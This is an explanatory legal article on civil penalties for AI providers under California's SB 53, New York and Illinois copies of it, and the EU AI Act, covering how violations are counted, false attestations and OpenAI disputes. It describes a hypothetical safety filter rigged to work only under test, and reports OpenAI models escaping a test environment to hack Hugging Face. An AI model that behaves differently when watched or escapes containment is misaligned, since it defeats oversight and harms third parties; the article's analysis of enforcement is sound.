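# Civil penalties for AI providers who defeat safety rules by ordinary means or attest falsely

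## Civil penalties, safety rules and attestations: the basic ideas

A civil penalty is money that a company or person must pay the state for breaking a law. It requires no criminal conviction and does not compensate a victim. Regulators have long sought civil penalties from dishonest investment advisers, appliance makers that withhold reports of defects, and phone companies that mishandle customer data. Legislators have now extended these penalties to AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or systems and make them available (called "developers" in US laws).

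The safety rules for AI providers are fairly new and much alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine US, European and industry frameworks up to June 2026, found the same four commitments in all of them: the provider writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses the risks of its models and reduces them. A provider can still ignore its framework, follow it on paper while switching off the protections it describes, or tell a regulator that all is well when it is not. Whether any of this costs the provider money depends on how the penalty works.

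### Damages, criminal fines and injunctions

Damages go to someone who has suffered a loss, and the size of the loss sets the amount, but a civil penalty requires no loss. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a $300,000 penalty that the SEC, the securities regulator, had imposed on the fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm for misleading investors. The majority held that such penalties are "designed to punish and deter, not to compensate". The SEC can impose one when no investor has lost money, and it need not give investors any of the proceeds. Civil penalties therefore suit AI safety rules fairly well, since many of those rules concern disasters that have not happened yet.

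A criminal fine also punishes, which makes it harder to distinguish from a civil penalty. The University of Texas' teaching table, *Differences between Civil and Criminal Trials*, lists punishment under criminal trials and compensation under civil ones. A civil penalty fits neither category neatly because it is meant to punish but requires only the lighter civil burden of proof. In Hudson v. United States (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether a punishment is civil or criminal depends, at least initially, on what the legislature intended. The defendants were bank officers who had already paid civil fines over illegal loans. Prosecutors could still charge them for the same acts, as Annenberg Classroom's *Civil Penalty Does Not Bar Criminal Prosecution Based On Same Acts* explains.

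A company that pays a civil penalty can still be prosecuted. The Consumer Product Safety Act, the US law on dangerous household goods, provides for both civil and criminal sanctions. A criminal clause immediately follows the civil one, the U.S. Code's *§ 2069. Civil penalties*. It allows up to five years in prison for a knowing and wilful violation, and directors who authorised the violation can be personally liable.

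An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It governs future conduct, while a penalty punishes past violations. A court imposed both in *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2017). Spectrum sold Black & Decker coffeemakers whose carafe handles cracked and broke. It reported the defect to the regulator nearly two years after its duty to do so had become unmistakable, and it shipped another 641 of the machines after the recall. Those violations were enough for the penalty, but to get the injunction the government also had to show a reasonable likelihood of future violations. It succeeded partly because Spectrum could not point to any meaningful independent audit of its repaired compliance system.

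### The parts of a penalty regime

Every penalty enforces a duty. In product law, the legislature writes the duty, such as to report a dangerous defect or not to sell a recalled product. But under the penalty clause of California's SB 53, section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, a large developer can owe a penalty for failing to comply with its own frontier AI framework, the document in which it sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Because the developer writes the framework itself, it has some reason to promise little.

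Someone must also have the power to act on a breach. In California, only the Attorney General can act, and only by suing. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models directly under Article 101 of the consolidated EU AI Act. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The position is more complicated for US federal agencies. The Jarkesy majority held that the SEC could not impose fraud penalties through its own in-house judges, because the claim closely resembled common-law fraud and so gave the defendant a right to a jury. Then in June 2026 the Court voted eight to one to uphold penalties of roughly $12 million to $80 million that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered four phone carriers to pay over customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's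 *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that those orders are not binding. A carrier can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the whole case afresh before a jury.

A false attestation closely resembles common-law fraud, so a federal AI regulator would probably need to make a jury available at some stage to punish one. Punishing the breach of a technical safety rule with no common-law counterpart may not require a jury. The Jarkesy majority distinguished, but did not overrule, an older decision that let the workplace-safety agency penalise employers without one. Whether the regulator must prove its case in court or can use its own proceedings may therefore depend on which violation it alleges.

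The standard of proof is usually the ordinary civil one, preponderance of the evidence, which requires showing that a violation is more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that this standard applies even to securities fraud, although common-law fraud traditionally required stronger proof.

The knowledge requirement, what the enforcer must prove about the company's state of mind, varies much more. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act a company must have acted "knowingly", but the U.S. Code defines the word to include what a reasonable person would have known after taking due care, and the Spectrum judge called it a low bar. One route open to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is much stricter. According to the National Law Review, this route requires the agency to prove actual knowledge, so before any violation it sends companies a notice that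 describes the forbidden conduct. Article 101 requires intention or negligence. SB 53's penalty clause has no general knowledge requirement, but the law's ban on false statements exempts those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded.

The size of a penalty can also depend on the defendant's state of mind. In securities law, any violation exposes the defendant to a first tier of penalties. A second, higher tier applies if the violation involved fraud, or deliberate or reckless disregard of the rules. The third applies if such a violation also results in substantial gains, substantial losses or a significant risk of such losses.

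The ceiling is the largest penalty allowed for one violation or one group of violations. California's is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Article 101 sets it at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For consumer products, the Office of Senator Welch's *CAP Act One Pager* (2026) lists current ceilings of $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series.

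Penalties vary in how close they come to the maximum. The treadmill seller Johnson Health Trading agreed in August 2026 to pay $16.875 million for reporting a defect late, just under the limit for one series of violations. In January the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) had provisionally accepted $14.15 million from Clorox. Spectrum, which fought its case in court, paid far less than either.

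### How the counting rule changes the total

The maximum total penalty under a "per violation" ceiling depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose the ceiling is $1 million per violation, and a provider's published framework requires a filter to screen every request for help making dangerous pathogens. An engineer changes one setting, which turns the filter off on three models, and nobody turns it back on for 40 days.

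| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each act (the change of setting) | 1 | $1 million |
| Each product (the models affected) | 3 | $3 million |
| Each day | 40 | $40 million |
| Each product on each day | 120 | $120 million |

The facts are the same in every row. The provider's lawyers will argue for the first row and the enforcer's for a later one. In California both sides could make their case, because the penalty clause of SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. Older statutes often do, such as *15 USC 3414*, on natural gas, which has the same $1 million ceiling but counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation.

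The Consumer Product Safety Act counts violations in different ways. Most count once per product. Failures over record-keeping and similar duties count once per failure, and again for each day they continue. The Act then caps the total penalty for any related series of violations. Without the cap, penalties could be enormous. In the Mirama case of 2004, which FindLaw reproduces, a federal appeals court treated every unreported unit as a separate offence. Spectrum had distributed about 159,000 coffeemakers, which sold at about $75. At $100,000 each, the theoretical maximum without the cap would be $15.9 billion.

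The cap limited Spectrum's penalty to $15.15 million for late reporting and the same again for selling recalled machines. The judge based the late-reporting penalty on customer complaints. He charged $10 for each early complaint, roughly the profit on a machine, then $75, roughly its price, and then doubled that amount for every further six months that Spectrum did not report. That came to $821,675, and the recalled machines added $1,115,000. The total, about $1.94 million, was about 6% of the maximum and not much more than the $1.48 million in profit that Spectrum reported on the coffeemakers.

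Coffeemakers can be counted individually, but it is much less clear what the "product" would be when a single AI model serves millions of people. A legislature that wants per-product counting for AI will have to define the term.

### Breach, defeat and false attestation

The pathogen filter can go wrong in ways that differ legally. A provider that removes the filter and announces the removal has openly broken its safety rule. Anyone can compare the rule with the provider's conduct, and any dispute is likely to be about whether the rule applied.

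Suppose instead that the provider leaves the filter installed and documented but sets it to run only on requests that look like an evaluator's test. The provider has then defeated a safeguard. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that puts a safety rule into effect, and defeating it means bypassing it, or making it ineffective while it still appears to be in place. Vehicle emissions law calls the equivalent in a car a defeat device. An outsider who tests the model will see a working filter, so the proof has to come from inside the system or from comparing test results with normal use.

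An attestation is a formal statement to a regulator, a buyer or the public that a product or company meets a requirement. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them from AI providers. An early draft called for a yearly certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer under penalty of perjury. A later version called for a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General. If a provider states that its filter screens every request, and the filter does not, the attestation is false even if no one has ever asked the model about pathogens or the model is too weak to help. Liability depends on the statement, the facts at the time and, under some laws, what the signer knew.

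A provider can break its framework, defeat a safeguard and attest falsely in one act, such as releasing a model with the rigged filter alongside a compliance document that describes the filter as fully working. The breach of the framework still counts even though it is hidden. This raises the counting problem again, which is whether the enforcer may collect one penalty or three.

Existing AI law names two of these wrongs. The California Business and Professions Code lists a prohibited false statement separately from a failure to follow the framework, and the AI Act separates infringing its provisions from supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Neither penalty clause lists defeating a safeguard, so an enforcer who finds a rigged filter has to charge it as a breach, a falsehood or both.

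### When users do the defeating

In those examples the provider rigged its own filter. Often, though, users get past a safeguard without the provider tampering with it, for example by rewording a blocked question until the model answers. The case against the provider is then weaker, and how much weaker depends on what the provider promised. If it committed in its framework only to having a filter, a weak one may well comply, but if it committed to blocking such answers, an easy bypass is evidence of a breach. If the provider told buyers that the filter was robust after its own testers had beaten it in an afternoon, the false attestation may be the easiest violation to prove.

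The knowledge requirement also separates the two situations. A provider that disables its own safeguard can hardly deny knowing about it, but one that ships a weak safeguard may not know it is weak. That ignorance could be a good defence where the enforcer must prove actual knowledge, as on the FTC's stricter route. It probably is not a defence under a due-care standard, like the one for consumer products, if simple testing would have revealed the problem. It therefore matters whether users got past the safeguard by ordinary means (normal use, standard settings or readily available tools) rather than by rare skill or exceptional effort. The more ordinary the means, the less believable it is that a careful provider would have missed them.

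Some cases fall in between, where a company weakens its own safeguard without setting out to deceive anyone. Spectrum placed an electronic "hold" on its recalled coffeemakers, then revised the hold to let further shipments in from China, and never used a software function that could have blocked the product altogether. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that the resulting sales were inadvertent, but still found the hold "grossly inadequate". It set the penalty at $1,000 for each machine in the first batch and $2,000 for each in the second, which Spectrum sold when it was already on notice, having found recalled stock in its available inventory.

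"Ordinary means" and "safety ruleset" are descriptive phrases that no AI statute is known to use as of December 2026. "Safety ruleset" describes all the binding safety rules on a model, including those in the law, those that the provider has published and must follow, and the safeguards that carry them out. SB 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework", CSIS groups such documents under "safety and security protocol", and an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require a "public safety and child protection plan". The Californian and European penalty clauses don't mention how easily someone bypassed a safeguard. For now, ease of bypass can serve in a case only as evidence that the provider failed to follow its framework, infringed some other provision or misled someone about how well the safeguard worked.

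## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets the state collect a civil penalty from a large AI provider that breaks its own published safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of it, often word for word.

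Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Critics had objected to the bill's new liability for harm caused by AI and to its requirement that developers build shutdown capabilities into their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, the company, which knows most about its own models, writes and publishes the safety rules, and the state checks what the company tells it. Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced SB 1047, wrote SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law.

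### What SB 53 requires

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, sets out the duties of "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. Frontier developers with lower revenue must still publish a basic report on each release and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers.

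"Catastrophic risk" means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover a chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice.

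A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the risks of models that staff use inside the company. The law does not set the thresholds or specify the safeguards. According to the committee's summary, developers need only explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

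Developers must review the framework at least once a year. They can change it at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes a breach harder to excuse, because a provider that finds one of its own rules too strict for the next release can rewrite the rule and explain why instead of ignoring it.

Each new or substantially modified model needs a transparency report, which the developer can include in its system card, the document of test results that usually accompanies a release. A large developer's report must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer sends separate, confidential summaries about models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

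Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical safety incident require that someone has already suffered harm. Theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control of a model, for example, count only if they lead to death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts without any harm if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

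In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener called that a mistake. Under the law's definitions, a hack that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage can qualify only as deception of the developer. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

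The ban on false statements is broader. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The exception for good-faith statements applies only if they were also reasonable. If an executive sincerely believes that a pathogen filter screens every request, and announces this without ever having asked for the test results, the statement probably does not qualify because it was not reasonable.

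The penalty clause of the California Business and Professions Code covers a large developer that fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation.

### How the bill shrank in 2025

The cut in the ceiling from $10 million was one of a dozen or so changes that the Assembly committee listed as made "to address opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weaker as a result of lobbying by the tech industry. Several of the other changes may matter more than the money, because they affect whether the Attorney General ever learns of a violation:

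- Independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protection that employees responsible for critical safety risks kept.
- Risk assessments of models in internal use became confidential summaries instead of public documents.
- Some kinds of critical safety incident now require actual harm.

The amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and added the good-faith exception to the ban on false statements.

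*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance". That leaves press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions as the ways to detect violations. So far this seems accurate, since the known allegations under SB 53 came from a small non-profit that read OpenAI's published documents. Without the cuts, though, the bill may not have become law. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

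### New York and Illinois

New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Both use California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk and its good-faith exception. The laws differ mostly in their penalties, deadlines and checks.

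| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
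| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

*Section 1427 Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), the penalty clause in force from January, also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. That could help a provider whose safeguard a determined user has beaten. It would help less against a charge that the provider broke its own framework, because the state does not have to show that harm occurred.

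Illinois added the audit that California had dropped. Each year a large developer must hire an outside party to check its compliance with the framework and disclosure duties. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor has access to unredacted material and must describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs a certification of the results. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends one to the Attorney General. Failing to have an audit is a violation, in addition to the four in California's clause. The audit and framework duties start a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so the first audit reports are unlikely before 2028.

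OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and only five senators and no member of the House voted against it. At the signing, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

In all three states, only the Attorney General can recover these penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. California's law has no express bar, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and it lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. The New York and Illinois laws don't close the gap that the OpenAI hack exposed, because both repeat California's list of critical safety incidents almost exactly.

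### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to sort models by how dangerous their capabilities are. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level.

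These safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when that risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

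OpenAI also argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It said it had no definitive way to measure that ability, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he had read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

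The timing counts against OpenAI. SB 53 lets a developer amend its framework and explain why, but OpenAI instead put its interpretation in the report on the model that needed that interpretation to comply. Its best defence is probably that its framework was ambiguous, since a court may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. That defence is weaker for a company that wrote the rule itself than for one facing an unclear statute.

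Ambiguity in the framework would help a company less if the Attorney General charged it with making a false statement. The company would fail the good-faith test if it claimed to have followed the framework based on a reading it did not sincerely hold. But nothing in the public dispute suggests that OpenAI's reading was insincere.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI declares in it that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California law. The document covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation (such as using a model to interfere in an election) and loss of control, with three risk tiers for most of these. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model completes complex tasks less well than an expert and deceives only in narrow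 situations designed to make it deceive. In the highest tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can conceal its behaviour so well that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini and Nolan added that the system cards had no sections for the framework's categories.

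Whether this broke the framework depends on which clause one reads. In section 2.2 OpenAI states that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is looser than the commitment the reporters described, to assess every new model in all four categories and assign it a tier in each. Section 2.3, on whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, has no such qualification: "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". In section 4 OpenAI commits to documenting the results in a model report, which it equates with California's transparency report, and to publishing details of the assessments at launch. It does not expressly promise anywhere in the framework to publish the tier itself.

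The allegation is weakest on harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI never defined tiers and called its approach exploratory. It is stronger on cyber offence and weapons, where the tiers are concrete and OpenAI's reply matters most. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed to its published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, in which it had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. When it announced the newer framework, OpenAI had also described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A judge could reasonably decide that a published "critical" rating gives the public much the same information as a "Tier 3" rating.

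That reply does not work for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, and so no rating that could stand in for the missing tier. OpenAI could still say that its tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory", as the framework puts it, except for risks from AI that improves itself. But relying on that caveat would be awkward, because its models had just caused a public incident in the loss-of-control category.

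SB 53 gives the Attorney General a second argument, which depends less on OpenAI's wording. The transparency report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments that a developer made under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control and left out the result, it failed to publish a compliant document, whatever it had promised about tiers. If it never made the assessment, it had nothing to summarise, and the dispute again depends on what "appropriate and practicable" means. Only someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could tell which happened.

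No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known as of early December 2026. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California has taken OpenAI to court, but in a consumer-law case.

### What "per violation" would mean for OpenAI

SB 53's penalty clause covers several duties, and violations of some are harder to count than others. An unreported incident is easy to count. So is a false statement, unless the company repeats it on a website, in a system card and in an interview. Failures to follow a framework are harder to count because a framework contains dozens of commitments that apply continuously to every covered model.

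If a court accepted the September allegation for the three categories with defined tiers, it could find one continuing failure to follow the framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. It could instead count each release as a violation, for a maximum of $3 million, or each missing tier on each release, for $9 million. The Attorney General might also argue that every omission was both a breach of the framework and a defect in the transparency report, which would double the number of violations. Nolan wrote that the duration of noncompliance could affect the penalty, but the clause mentions only severity.

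Under the New York and Illinois ceilings, the maximum penalties for the same counts would be $1 million, $7 million and $25 million. These totals assume that a violation is "subsequent" if it happened after another violation. If a court decided that it must instead follow an earlier judgment, the maximum for three releases charged in a single lawsuit would be $3 million.

Illinois's law makes it harder to argue that safety violations should be counted by the day. A separate section requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with their ownership and contact details, and lets the state's emergency agency charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file it or to correct false information in it. The main penalty clause has no daily count. A provider's lawyers will argue that the legislature could have included one for safety violations and chose not to. If they are right,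 the penalty for a false address would grow every day while a false statement about catastrophic risk might be penalized only once, although the penalty for the address would take 1,000 days to reach $1 million.

### Whether the law rewards vaguer promises

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to promise little because it lets them choose their own rules. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini and Nolan. A promise to run a named test before every release is easy to break and easy to check, but it is very hard to show that a company has broken a promise to test "as appropriate".

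OpenAI's documents fit this worry fairly well. In February a definite rule in the Preparedness Framework exposed the company to an accusation of lawbreaking. In May it published a different document, with many qualifications, as its legally binding framework, and explained that the Preparedness Framework would cover practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI's more ambitious commitments are therefore mostly outside the document it can be penalised for breaking. This does not prove that the company was trying to avoid liability, since the May framework also had to satisfy the EU's code of practice and was specific enough about tiers for the Midas Project to base an allegation on it. Moving a promise to another document also leaves some legal risk, because the ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

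Lawyers have noticed the same incentive. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns companies that investors and regulators can compare the new safety disclosures with everything else the company says. It cites an investor lawsuit over the self-driving car company Cruise, in which the court allowed claims over the phrase "Level 4 autonomy", which an engineering standard defines, but not over "fully driverless". For public statements, the paper recommends plain, nontechnical language as "the safer course". A cautious legal department could easily apply the same reasoning to a safety framework and make it vague, though the paper does not recommend this. Investor lawsuits may also give the department more reason for caution than a $1 million penalty does.

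*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends SB 53's basic design. It argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they write detailed rules too early, they may entrench bad ones, but if they wait, they leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One works at the state office that receives incident reports, another is at Anthropic, and an adviser to the report is at OpenAI. Still, the report treats SB 53 as unfinished. It argues that California has yet to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should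 be.

This is a good argument against writing precise safeguards into a statute in 2025, but it is less convincing as an answer to the objection. A company that fears liability has no more reason to volunteer detail to provide evidence than to improve safety. Vague frameworks would also undermine the defence itself, since legislators learn little from a promise to do whatever is appropriate. Much then depends on verification, and California removed the audits that would have provided it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

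Illinois's audits should help expose broken promises but will do less about weak ones, because an auditor will rarely find a clear deviation from a commitment to act "where appropriate and practicable". New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" is more useful against weak promises. All three penalty clauses cover the failure to publish a *compliant* document, so New York's Attorney General could argue that a framework is too vague to comply. California's could try the same argument, but it would be weaker because its statute requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each topic.

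Another bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, would address the problem more directly. It would require a large developer to write a plan that, if successfully implemented, "would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk". It would also prohibit the developer from deploying a model that posed such a risk, whatever the plan said. Courts would have to decide what "unreasonable" means, which would lead to disputes, but a company could not meet the standard by promising very little. SB 315, the bill that became law, has no equivalent.

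## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its maximum fines mainly as a share of a company's worldwide turnover, so they rise with the company's size, whereas SB 53 caps each penalty at $1 million for companies of any size. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Commission gained the power to fine these models' providers on 2 August 2026 and had announced no fines by early December.

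The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. PPC Land, a trade news site, notes that the Act presumes a model above 10^25 computing operations to have high-impact capabilities, which bring it under these rules. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no minimum revenue. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, full enforcement for models that were on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027.

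### The fine tiers

The Act treats a model and the product built on it separately. Article 101 sets the fines for providers of general-purpose models, and Article 99 sets the fines for AI systems, the finished products that people use. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, a copy of the penalty chapter as amended in 2026, shows three tiers of fines under Article 99. The table applies both articles to a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion.

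| Violation | Ceiling (whichever is higher) | Maximum at €50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice (Article 99) | 7% or €35 million | €3.5 billion |
| Most other breaches concerning AI systems (Article 99) | 3% or €15 million | €1.5 billion |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about an AI system (Article 99) | 1% or €7.5 million | €500 million |
| Any violation by a model provider, including misleading information (Article 101) | 3% or €15 million | €1.5 billion |

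The prohibited practices include, since 2 December 2026, offering AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The fixed sums do not affect large AI companies, because the percentage exceeds them once turnover passes €500 million (€750 million in the 1% tier). Under Article 99 a small or medium-sized business faces the lower of the two figures instead of the higher, but Article 101 has no such exception. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000 for an ordinary breach concerning an AI system and up to €15 million for one concerning a model, although the Commission would have to keep the latter fine proportionate.

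The ceilings on fines for false information are also odd. A company that misleads the authorities about its chatbot can be fined up to 1% of turnover, while one that misleads the Commission about the model inside the chatbot can be fined up to 3%. Under Article 101, that 3% ceiling is the same as the one for the breach the lie conceals. The 1% ceiling is a weak deterrent for a company that has already broken the rules. If the breach could cost the company 3%, lying about it adds at most another 1% and may prevent the authorities from finding the breach.

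Neither article has a general ban like California's on false public statements. Article 99's lowest tier covers only information that a company gives to an authority, or to a body that certifies products, in reply to a request. Article 101 is worded more loosely and could perhaps cover a misleading report that a provider sent to the Commission unprompted, but probably not a blog post. But both articles cover incomplete information. A provider that answers a question about loss of control with every test result except the worst one risks a fine, even if each sentence in its answer is true.

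Articles 99 and 101 also differ in their knowledge requirements. Article 101 requires intention or negligence for any fine, whereas Article 99 treats it only as a factor in deciding whether to fine and how much. Other factors under Article 99 include the gravity and duration of the infringement, any profit from it, whether the company reported itself, and the "technical and organisational measures" it had in place. Arguments about how easily someone got past a safeguard fit most naturally under that last factor.

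### How the Commission investigates a model provider

The European Commission published draft rules of procedure in March 2026 and adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives 10 August as the date the regulation entered into force, eight days after the fining powers began.

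An investigation will usually start with a request for documents or information. The Commission can make this request without opening formal proceedings, and a provider that ignores it or sends a misleading reply already risks a fine.

The Commission can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the source code, the model weights, and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as any access that the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with this or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months.

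These powers are well suited to finding a defeated safeguard, such as the pathogen filter that runs only when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's cars cleaned up their emissions when they detected a laboratory. Outside testers would miss this, but investigators who can read the code and change the system's state while it runs have a reasonable chance of finding the setting that turns the filter off. The Commission can also order the provider to disable any logging that would record its access, which makes it harder for staff to recognise the tests and adjust the model during them.

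However, access is useful only if there are enough people to use it. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

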